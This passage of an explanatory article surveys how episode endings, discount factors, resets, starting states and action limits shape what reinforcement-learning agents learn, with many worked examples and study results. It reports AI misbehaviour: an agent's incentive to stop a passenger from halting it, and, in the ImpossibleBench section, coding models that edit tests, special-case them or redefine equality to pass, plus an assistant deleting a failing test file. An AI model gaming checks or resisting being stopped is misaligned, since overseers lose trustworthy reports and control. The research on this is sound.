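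This approach is useful when people can't describe what bothers them but can stop the car. However, discomfort affects the car's expected reward only if it makes a stop more likely, so a passenger who puts up with everything gets no protection. The car also has an incentive to prevent the passenger from stopping it, which the discussion of shutdown covers further.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply the current and future reward by a factor below 1 at each violation, as Chane-Sane and colleagues do. They show that this can represent maximizing reward while keeping the probability of "surviving" to a random time above a chosen level. Survival is part of the calculation, and the robot can fail to survive without physically breaking down. They also prove that adding a constant to every reward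 adds exactly that constant times the survival probability to the objective (after scaling by 1 − γ), so the designer can use the constant to set how much survival matters compared with everything else.

Milosevic and colleagues recommend this for limits that apply at every step, such as the force on a joint. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, their method matched the realism of the best existing walking method and reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

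Ending an episode with a probability that rises with the size of the agent's violations is less suitable for enforcing a budget, such as a limit on total fuel or total exposure to radiation. Suppose the agent survives an episode with probability e^(−G), where G is the total size of its violations. A policy whose total is always 0.69 survives half the time. So does a policy whose total is 0 in half of its episodes and 1,000 in the other half, but its average total is 500, more than 700 times as high. A limit on the survival probability can't distinguish between these policies. The method also can't guarantee that the agent will never take a forbidden action.

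Another weakness of termination as a punishment is that its size depends on how much reward the agent has left to lose. A violation with δ = 0.25 removes 25 points when the agent's future reward is 100, but only 1 point when it is 4. The punishment is therefore weakest for an agent that is nearly finished or already doing badly, even if the violation would injure someone just as seriously. To account for harm to other people, the designer has to add a separate penalty to the reward.

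## Learning goals from people when episodes can end early

Designers often can't write down a reward function for what they want, so researchers have developed methods that learn goals from people. *Reward learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations, ratings or comparisons. *Imitation learning* trains an agent to behave like a demonstrator, often by learning a reward function. The designer usually still chooses the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode, and these choices can supply much of the goal that the method is supposed to learn from people.

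### How an ending gives away the goal

In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the episode ends at the top. A constant reward of 1 per step is enough to teach an agent to balance the pole, and a constant −1 is enough to teach it to reach the top quickly. A reward-learning method therefore only has to learn the sign of the reward. The designer provided the rest of the goal by choosing what ends an episode, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the method would do on a task without such an informative ending.

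Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analyzed this problem in adversarial imitation learning. In this approach, a neural network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, there are three common ways to turn it into a reward:

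| Reward per step | Sign | Bias when the end is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Keep the episode going |
| log D | Never positive | End the episode quickly |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | End it quickly early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the agent |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first bias with an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never steps back, so that step earns a reward of about 0. With the best possible discriminator, going from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30 each time, and reaching the goal earns about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.06 for the detour and 0.77 for the expert's route. The expert's route scores higher only if γ is below about 0.73.

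They then tested how much an agent could learn from this bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5, which made the reward a positive constant that contained no information from the demonstrations. On Hopper, a one-legged robot task, the agent still earned about 1,000 points per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score. It outperformed behavioral cloning, which trains an agent to copy demonstrated actions directly. The agent learned from the constant reward to avoid ending the episode, which also raised its score because Hopper's own scoring includes a bonus for surviving.

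The bias was harmful when the agent was supposed to finish quickly. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the agent 600 human demonstrations, but it failed completely with the always-positive reward.

### Learning a value for the end

Their correction is to learn the reward for having finished instead of assuming it is zero. They add a marker to the agent's observations that shows whether the episode is over, and the discriminator learns a reward rₐ for that condition. The agent receives this reward forever after the end, so the return from the last step becomes

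r + γrₐ/(1 − γ),

where r is the ordinary reward for that step. At γ = 0.99, an rₐ of 0.1 adds 9.9 points. If the expert usually finishes, finishing can now be worth more than going in circles. With this correction, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

Even with the correction, the end of an episode reveals the goal. The documentation for *imitation*, an open-source library of reward and imitation learning methods (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), explains that the correction only lets every algorithm exploit this leak equally. In MountainCar, for example, the demonstrations all end at the top of the hill. Once the method has learned that finishing is good, the termination condition still directs the agent there.

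*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two very small tasks designed to detect bias for or against ending an episode. The agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should continue in the first and stop in the second.

Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL, a well-known adversarial method. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one task could easily mistake the implementation's bias for an ability to learn from demonstrations.

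They also tested a method that learns from comparisons between short segments of behavior. Its performance ranged from random to expert-level, depending on the random seed. The implementation compared segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks. The comparisons therefore contained no information about whether longer episodes were better, and the agent kept whatever reward function it started with. People who compare equal-length clips can't directly express a preference about how long an episode should last.

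### When there are good and bad endings

An episode may end because the agent succeeded or because it broke something. Kostrikov and colleagues mark the end of an episode and set every other part of the observation to zero, so both endings look the same. The discriminator can still distinguish the steps just before the end, but the reward for having finished can outweigh the difference in reward between those steps.

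*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested this on small grid tasks. In Empty, the episode ends only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift, the episode ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

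| Reward | Empty | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned value for the end | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

An agent trained with a constant penalty solved Empty without any demonstrations, as expected given the leak. In GoToDoor, the agent with a learned value for the end of the episode succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as if it had picked a door at random.

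Jena and colleagues recommend the reward that can take either sign, which did best in their comparison. They show that with a perfect discriminator, this reward never makes looping or stopping early better than copying the expert. But Kostrikov and colleagues found that it could also lead agents to end episodes early, because an untrained agent is easy to recognize and receives mostly negative rewards. The comparison is also limited because Jena and colleagues used their own version of the correction and trained each agent only three times.

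### Why the imitation library rejects variable-length episodes

By default, the imitation library stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL (a related adversarial method) or the library's preference-comparison method on variable-length episodes. It skips this check for behavioral cloning and DAgger, which also copies actions, because both learn from individual steps and so can't exploit an episode's ending.

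The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes for testing. It cites a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, who removed variable-length episodes from their experiments so that human feedback would be the agent's "only guidance about what it ought to do". A related library, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common tasks.

Users can override the error. According to the documentation, this is acceptable for studying the bias, for checking that software still runs, and for tasks where the ending reveals little about the goal. For example, ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals almost nothing about how to solve a Rubik's cube. Researchers should still disclose that the ending provides some information.

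Fixing the episode length may not remove every clue about the original reward. One method sends the agent back to the start whenever the original task would have ended, and lets the episode continue. In a proposed change to seals, PavelCz (2022) gave this reset its own step with zero reward, to reveal less about the original reward, but the agent's observations still show that a reset has happened.

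The library's rule is sensible for benchmarks, which measure how much a method has learned from people. A designer who wants a working robot may be happy to specify part of the goal through the condition that ends an episode, but they should not then assume that the robot learned the whole goal from its demonstrator.

### When praise rewards going in circles

A person can also teach an agent by watching it and pressing keys to reward or punish it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied which discount factors and kinds of episode work with this feedback.

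People tend to give more reward than punishment. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers did so even in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone examined records from 46 people who trained agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car, and found that 45 gave more positive than negative reward. Eight of the Tetris trainers did so even though their agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

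This generosity causes trouble when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the agent may collect more reward by going in circles, like the delivery robot with a bonus for every step. Knox and Stone use the term *positive circuit* for a loop that brings more praise than punishment. At γ = 1, repeating any positive circuit forever is worth more than reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward.

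Knox and Stone first took 19 models of human reward, each fitted to one person's feedback in the mountain car task, and trained agents on them at different values of γ. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. With every model, the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agent at γ = 0. However, the people had trained agents with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to more far-sighted ones.

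The next experiment addressed this by having people train agents live at the γ being tested. In a grid of 30 cells, the agent had to find water at least 19 moves away, and each of 42 online participants trained it with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose. With only 7 to 10 people per setting, agents at γ = 0 still did significantly better than those at 0.9 or 1. Of the 42 reward models that resulted, 35, or 83%, contained a positive circuit. (The article's preview of its results gives 86.6%.)

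Trainers adapted their feedback to the agent. Everyone who trained an agent with γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most people with γ at 0.99 or above gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Half of those who gave mostly negative reward still created a positive circuit.

The designer could prevent positive circuits by making all feedback negative, but this works only if every ending is a success. Knox and Stone wanted to let trainers decide which endings were good.

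### Making the task continue

Instead, they made the task continuing, so that reaching the water sent the agent back to the start rather than ending its chance to earn reward from the trainer. In this version, with 107 trainers, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and generous trainers no longer got worse results than harsh ones.

A high γ then had an advantage. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably and blocked their usual path. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99, 18 also reached the goal from every one of ten starting cells off the usual path. These agents had apparently learned something about where the goal was, while agents with a lower γ had mostly learned which moves their trainer liked.

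In these experiments, the agent recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step. That is impossible in large tasks, so most practical algorithms concentrate updates on states near the agent, which Knox and Stone call *locally biased* updating. With such an algorithm, the median agent in the continuing grid task needed 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the original algorithm.

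Positive reward is again a likely cause. The agent initially values every state at 0, and praise raises the values of states it has visited or considered. The agent then stays where it is because nearby states look better than distant ones, even the distant ones around the goal. In the grid, these agents did not clearly perform better when the task was continuing than when it was episodic. On the mountain car, a continuing task helped locally biased agents when γ was 0.3 or higher, but they still performed poorly when γ was above 0.9.

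Knox and Stone then added a pit closer to the start than the water. The original algorithm in the continuing task again did best. With episodes, the locally biased algorithm reached the goal more often than the original one, even though it was worse at maximizing reward. Knox and Stone suspect that it was less able to find the positive circuits. If so, it did better at the task because it was worse at optimizing the wrong objective.

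Knox and Stone suspected in an earlier paper on the episodic experiments, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that γ = 0 would generally be best for common episodic tasks. The later article recommends either a low γ or a continuing task, and favors a low γ for current applications because of the trouble with local updates. Other researchers had already used unusually low values with human feedback, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. The experiments give a good reason for doing so, though both tasks were simple and another way of giving feedback might change the results.

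### Separating what people want from how patient they are

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behavior, and the result depends on the discount factor that the observer assumes. Suppose a mechanic faces the repair robot's choice between a quick fix in 1 step and a full repair in 5, and always chooses the quick fix. The mechanic may care little about full repairs or may just be impatient. If the quick fix is worth 5, the full repair must be worth less than 5/γ⁴:

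| Assumed γ | Upper limit on the full repair's value |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 |
| 0.90 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 5.2 |

Suppose the mechanic values the full repair at 8 and has a γ of 0.8. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.99 might conclude that the mechanic values the full repair at only 5. Both descriptions predict the quick fix, so the error does no harm until something changes. If a new tool shortens the full repair to 2 steps, the mechanic will switch to it, because 8 × 0.8² = 5.12 is more than 5 × 0.8 = 4. A robot using the observer's estimates would still choose the quick fix, because 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 is more than 5 × 0.99² = 4.90.

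Economists face the same difficulty with *dynamic discrete choice models*, which describe people making repeated choices that affect their later options. John Rust in 1994 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002 showed that, without further assumptions, choices don't determine the discount factor. For any discount factor, some set of rewards explains the choices equally well, so watching the same people in the same situation for longer doesn't reveal which discount factor they use.

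One solution is to find something that changes a person's future rewards but not the present one, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose people can accept or refuse a task with a delayed payment, and their log odds of accepting equal the payment's discounted value. If the log odds are 1.8 when the payment is one step away and 1.62 when it is two steps away, then γ is 1.62/1.8 = 0.9, and the undiscounted payment is worth 2. This assumes that the delay doesn't affect the payment's value in any other way.

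*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to one. For example, suppose an offer brings a benefit of 14 on the next step and a loss of 10 on the step after, and someone values it at 4.5 today. Their discount factor γ then satisfies 14γ − 10γ² = 4.5, which is true for both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The paper also shows that these restrictions rule out some patterns of choice, so data can sometimes reveal that a restriction is wrong.

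*Present-biased* models describe people who are especially impatient about the present. They use one discount factor for each step of delay and another that reduces all future rewards compared with immediate ones. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both factors requires at least two exclusion restrictions. For any pair of discount factors that satisfies these restrictions, some set of rewards again explains the choices.

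### How a wrong discount factor distorts the reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Apart from multiplying by a positive number and making changes that average out over chance events, the only allowed change is *potential shaping*. This assigns a number Φ to each state and adds

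γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Suppose Φ is 10 in a workshop and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Entering the workshop adds 9 and leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two changes cancel.

The points added on entering and subtracted on leaving no longer cancel if γ is different. At γ = 0.99, the 10 points subtracted on leaving are worth 9.9 at the time of entry, so each such visit carries a penalty of 0.9. An observer who wrongly assumes that a person's γ is 0.9 can't tell from behavior whether the reward function should include this shaping. The reward functions with and without it fit equally well under the assumed γ but rank policies differently under the person's real γ. If Φ is 1,000 instead of 10, the penalty is 90. Even a tiny error in γ can cause a large error in the reward if Φ is large enough.

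Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the assumed model of behavior, including its discount factor, can cause very large errors. Typical errors may be much smaller, because a method that favors small or simple rewards would probably not choose a Φ of 1,000. An error in the reward also matters less to someone who only wants to copy the behavior in the same environment.

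An observer who wants to learn the discount factor along with the reward needs additional evidence, such as an exclusion restriction or choices whose rewards are already known. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both a person's reward and their way of making decisions from a single set of data.

Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for inferring a person's discount function when the rewards are known. It uses the moments when the person switches from one action to another, such as from spending income to investing it. The two actions should be equally valuable at that moment, so the method searches for the discount function that makes their values match. In two simulated tasks, it found a discount function close to the one that had generated the data.

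A researcher could first apply this method to choices about money, then use the resulting discount function to infer what the same person wants in another task. This would separate patience from reward only if the person is equally patient in both settings, which the researcher would have to check.

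## Resets, starting states and available actions

Because training usually restores the environment after each episode, lasting damage costs the agent nothing, as with the repair robot's workbench.

### A shortcut that breaks a vase

Suppose a household robot has two jobs, each a separate episode that earns 10 points on completion. The first is to carry a box across a room. The direct route takes 4 steps but knocks over a vase, and the route around the vase takes 6. The second is to put flowers in the vase, which takes 4 steps. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

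| Route in the first job | First job | Second job, vase restored | Second job, vase still broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.15 | 8.15 | 0 |
| Around the vase | 7.35 | 8.15 | (vase intact) 8.15 |

If a reset restores the vase, the direct route yields 16.3 points over the two jobs and the longer route yields 15.5. In a home where nobody replaces the vase, the direct route yields 8.15 and the longer route still yields 15.5.

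Removing the reset gives the robot a reason to protect the vase only if the return also covers later jobs. If the return stops when the first job ends, the direct route still scores higher, and the robot fails at the second job. The later job doesn't have to be certain. If the robot will need the vase with probability p, the detour lowers the return by 0.79 points but avoids an expected loss of 8.15p, so it is worthwhile when p is above about 10%.

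*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that moves colored blocks in an environment that stays as the robot leaves it between jobs. A planner that didn't account for later jobs put a white block in the blue region during the first job, then had to move it again when the second job needed that region. A planner that estimated the work future jobs would require moved the block straight to the white region, which took slightly more work.

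### Agents that learn to undo their actions

On a real robot, a reset often means a person has to put everything back by hand. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce this work by training two policies that take turns. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy returns the environment to a starting state. Before each forward action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the algorithm cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

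In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, this method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. In a task where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

The threshold also favors goals the agent can return from, even when the designer's reward doesn't. In one small grid, two goals gave the same reward, but the agent could return from only one of them. The reset policy blocked the agent from reaching the other.

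Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. An agent also can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, so some damage happens first.

In another experiment, with neither kind of reset, an agent learning to swing a ball into a cup caught the ball and then kept it there, which earned the maximum reward on every step. It got no further practice at catching, and failed when a test began with the ball hanging below the cup. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to learn to catch the ball or only to keep it in the cup.

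*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines two ways to score an agent that learns without frequent resets. The first is how well the finished policy performs on fresh attempts from the usual starting states. The second is the agent's average reward over its whole life, including training. The first suits a cleaning robot that learns in a laboratory before it is sold, and the second suits one that learns in its owner's home.

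Standard training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives final scores, out of 1, on fresh attempts at three of the tasks.

| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare resets, ordinary algorithm | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
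| Rare resets, learned reset policy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, planned sequence of practice starts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Learning to undo the task was enough for the mug and the door but not for the peg, which tended to get stuck around the box it was supposed to go into. The ordinary algorithm earned the most lifetime reward on two of the six tasks, probably because it stayed at the goal once it got there, like the agent that kept the ball in the cup.

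A more recent review, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), notes that this benchmark still includes occasional outside resets, so it doesn't show how agents would learn without any. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent keeps adapting when its goal changes without warning, as a household robot's goal presumably would.

### Charging for damage by what it prevents

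Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the start doesn't discourage side effects when the task itself is irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette. Once the agent has broken an egg, it can't return to the start, so it loses no more of this reward by setting the kitchen on fire.

Their alternative rewards the agent for how well it could do other tasks afterwards, in the same environment and without a reset. Each future task is to reach some goal state. If the quickest route to that state takes n steps, the task is worth γⁿ, and if the state is out of reach, it is worth nothing. The extra reward is the average over all possible goal states, multiplied by a number that sets its importance. A broken vase makes every goal state with an intact vase unreachable, so breaking it lowers the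 extra reward even if the designer never mentioned vases.

Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible can also give it a reason to interfere. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer who will eat it. Many future tasks need the sushi, so the agent earns more by taking it away from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. If a goal is n steps away for the agent and m steps away for the imaginary one, the task is worth γ to the power of whichever number is larger. If the customer eats the sushi under the baseline policy, tasks that need it are worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by taking it.

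The tests used small grids. The sushi column of the table shows how often the agent interfered per episode, and the other columns show the number of side effects. In the box task, every route to the goal moves a box irreversibly, but only one pushes it into a corner. In the coin task, the agent has to collect two coins and may trap two boxes on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins |
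|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from calculating the value of each future task exactly, which is possible only in very small environments. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent caused 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase task and 0.53 in the coin task. These are still many fewer than without the extra reward, but a real household is far more complex than these test environments.

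The designer still has to choose the future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues give every goal state the same weight, so moving a chair out of reach could incur as large a penalty as breaking an heirloom if both ruled out the same number of states. They suggest learning the weights from people, which would add information about what people value.

Software agents raise the same problem. Language models that write code often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that the developer can discard afterwards. If training discards the sandbox after every attempt, deleting a file doesn't lower the agent's score unless the scoring checks for it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when its code failed the tests. Disposable sandboxes may not have caused this, because deleting a failing test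 can also raise the score directly. But a designer who wants agents to be careful with other people's files could score the final state of the whole sandbox, or give the agent several tasks in the same sandbox and calculate the return over all of them.

### Where episodes begin

A reset determines where the next episode starts. Each situation counts toward the expected return in proportion to how often episodes start in it or reach it.

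Suppose a walking robot can use a fast gait or a careful one. The fast gait earns 2 points more on dry ground and 100 points fewer on ice, and the robot can't tell which surface it is on until it slips. The fast gait has the higher average return if fewer than about 2% of episodes start on ice. Starting 1% of episodes on ice therefore produces a fast robot, while starting 5% there produces a careful one, with no change to the reward. Copying the true frequency of ice isn't neutral either, because the designer may think the reward understates how bad a fall is.

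*Learning to Locomote* measured the effect of starting states on simulated walkers. The standard versions of these tasks begin every episode in almost the same pose. The researchers widened the range of starting poses, up to the full range of every joint, then compared agents that had trained on the wider range with agents that had trained on the standard one. These are the scores for a two-legged walker:

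| Starting poses in the test | Trained on the same range | Trained on the standard range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% of joint range | 2,359 | 644 |
| 50% of joint range | 1,793 | 199 |
| Full joint range | 585 | 10 |

The walker with standard training had learned to walk from one pose and could barely walk from others. A four-legged robot lost about half its score in the same comparison, while a robot called HalfCheetah lost nothing, so the effect depends on the robot's body. Agents also learned more slowly when trained from a wider range of starting poses. The tests in the lower rows are harder, so the falling scores in the middle column don't show that this wider training makes an agent worse at the standard task.

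Frequent resets can have a similar narrowing effect. Sharma and colleagues took agents that had learned to move the mug and started them from random positions. The score fell by 37.4% for the agent trained with frequent resets, but by 14.3% and 2% for two agents trained with rare ones. Frequent resets had kept the first agent near the usual starting and goal positions, while the other two had wandered further and had to find their way back.

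### What an agent cannot do

Removing an action is safer than penalizing it in one respect, because an agent will accept a penalty whenever the action brings enough reward to outweigh it. If a robot's joints have a force limit, for example, the robot can't exceed it however much reward that would bring. But *Learning to Locomote* cites experiments in which a tight force limit stopped a simulated robot from learning to walk at all. Loose limits led to higher reward in those experiments, but they can produce unnatural movement. The paper suggests starting with a loose limit and tightening it during training.

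The way a designer represents actions can also favor some behaviors. The walkers normally choose how much force to apply at each joint. In another version, they chose a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller applied the force needed to reach it. Agents that chose angles often learned faster at first but sometimes settled on a lower score. A walker that chooses angles can stand still and collect the survival bonus by repeating the same angles. Collecting the same bonus without walking is much harder when the walker has to choose forces.

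How often the agent may act also affects its performance. When the researchers made agents repeat each action several times, two of the robots did worse, a humanoid did best with three or four repetitions, and a four-legged robot did best with two. Some of this difference may come from γ, because repeating actions also lengthens the horizon in seconds.

### AlphaStar's speed limit

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player may control hundreds of units in real time. Its reward for the result was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so winning through faster clicking earned the same reward as winning through better strategy. Some earlier programs had executed tens of thousands of actions per minute, which no person can do.

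DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, and required it to move a camera around the map as a person does. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each of these actions can count as up to three in the game's own measure of speed, so the limit by that measure could be as high as 792 a minute. AlphaStar also had a delay of about 0.11 seconds between seeing something and responding. Under these conditions, it ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

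Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches, so they consulted professional players and the game's publisher. Dario Wünsch, a professional player, said that AlphaStar's play "feels very fair". His opinion is informed but not independent, because he had helped DeepMind set the limits and coauthored the paper.

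AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that a fair comparison has to consider not only how many actions each side takes, but also how accurately it uses the mouse, how many of its actions happen in combat, and how it controls the camera. For instance, AlphaStar could select any set of units more flexibly than a person can, although Vinyals and colleagues say that it didn't seem to exploit this in practice.

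AlphaStar's developers also tried different limits on how fast the agent could act, using a simplified version of the training. Stricter limits made AlphaStar weaker, as expected, but so did looser ones. The developers suggest that an agent that can act faster may refine its small-scale combat instead of learning varied strategies. If so, a limit chosen for fairness also helped the agent learn.

### What "do nothing" assumes

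Many methods for preventing side effects compare each action with doing nothing, which requires the designer to say what doing nothing means. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize an agent for changing its ability to earn other rewards. The penalty for an action a in state s is

|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, nothing)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, nothing)| + …

where each Q is the highest return the agent could get under one of the other reward functions. These can be random. In one of their small grid tasks, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

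The formula uses one of three possible baselines, and each comes with an assumption about which state of the world people want.

| Compare the world with | Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How it was at the start | People had already arranged it well | The agent pays for ordinary change, such as the hands of a clock moving |
| How it would be if the agent had never acted | Things turn out well without the agent | The agent rescues a vase for a reward, then throws it away |
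| How it would be if the agent did nothing now | People and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

Turner and colleagues prefer the last baseline because, under the second, the rescued vase counts as a change for as long as it exists, so the agent can reduce its penalty by destroying it. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the second because, once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. The last baseline therefore gives the agent no reason to go back and close the door.

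In both examples, the agent could undo a result of its own earlier action. It should close the door but not throw away the vase, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task and letting in the wind was not. Neither baseline contains information about which results were the purpose of the task.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. For a car at highway speed, it could mean holding the wheel still, braking or switching off the computer, and the results would be very different. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not it is safe. Bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause don't count against it, so the task treats causing harm differently from allowing it. That seems right for a robot in a sushi restaurant, but the designer of a robot that looks after patients would probably want a different baseline.

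### When an agent has no way to stop

A missing action can leave an agent with only bad choices. To measure how often language models cheat, Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. In some cases, the same test required two different answers. A program could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

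Zhong and colleagues instructed models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the software around the models gave them no way to end the attempt and kept reporting that their submissions had failed. The researchers then let the models end an attempt immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the contradictory versions of 349 realistic programming tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on about half of the tasks, improved much less. Scores on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

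The new option came with an instruction to use it, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Instructions alone can matter a lot. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest one. But on the realistic tasks, a looser prompt raised its cheating rate only from 54% to 66%, so the option to stop made more difference there.

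Removing actions also helped. When the models couldn't see the tests, cheating almost never succeeded, but they also did worse on solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less well for models that cheated in other ways.

These experiments used models that had already finished training. A designer who includes the option to ask for help during training also has to decide how many points it earns. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and failing earns 0. Zhong and colleagues found that the better of two AI monitors caught at most 65% of cheating on the realistic tasks. If a model can always pass by cheating and loses the point only when caught, cheating earns at least 0.35 points on average, so asking for help has to earn more than that. But then the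 model also scores higher by asking for help on any solvable task where its chance of honest success is below 35%. The designer can avoid this by rewarding a request only when a person confirms that the task is faulty, which takes that person's time.

### Letting a model end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations with users, in order to protect the models. Anthropic said its tests had shown a "pattern of apparent distress" when people asked Claude for harmful content, The Independent reported. The company said it was "highly uncertain" about whether Claude has any moral status, and presented the change as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems.

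Anthropic restricted Claude's option to end conversations to extreme cases of persistent abuse. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* gives requests for sexual content involving minors as an example. According to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, Claude may end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect it have failed, and not when users might be about to harm themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

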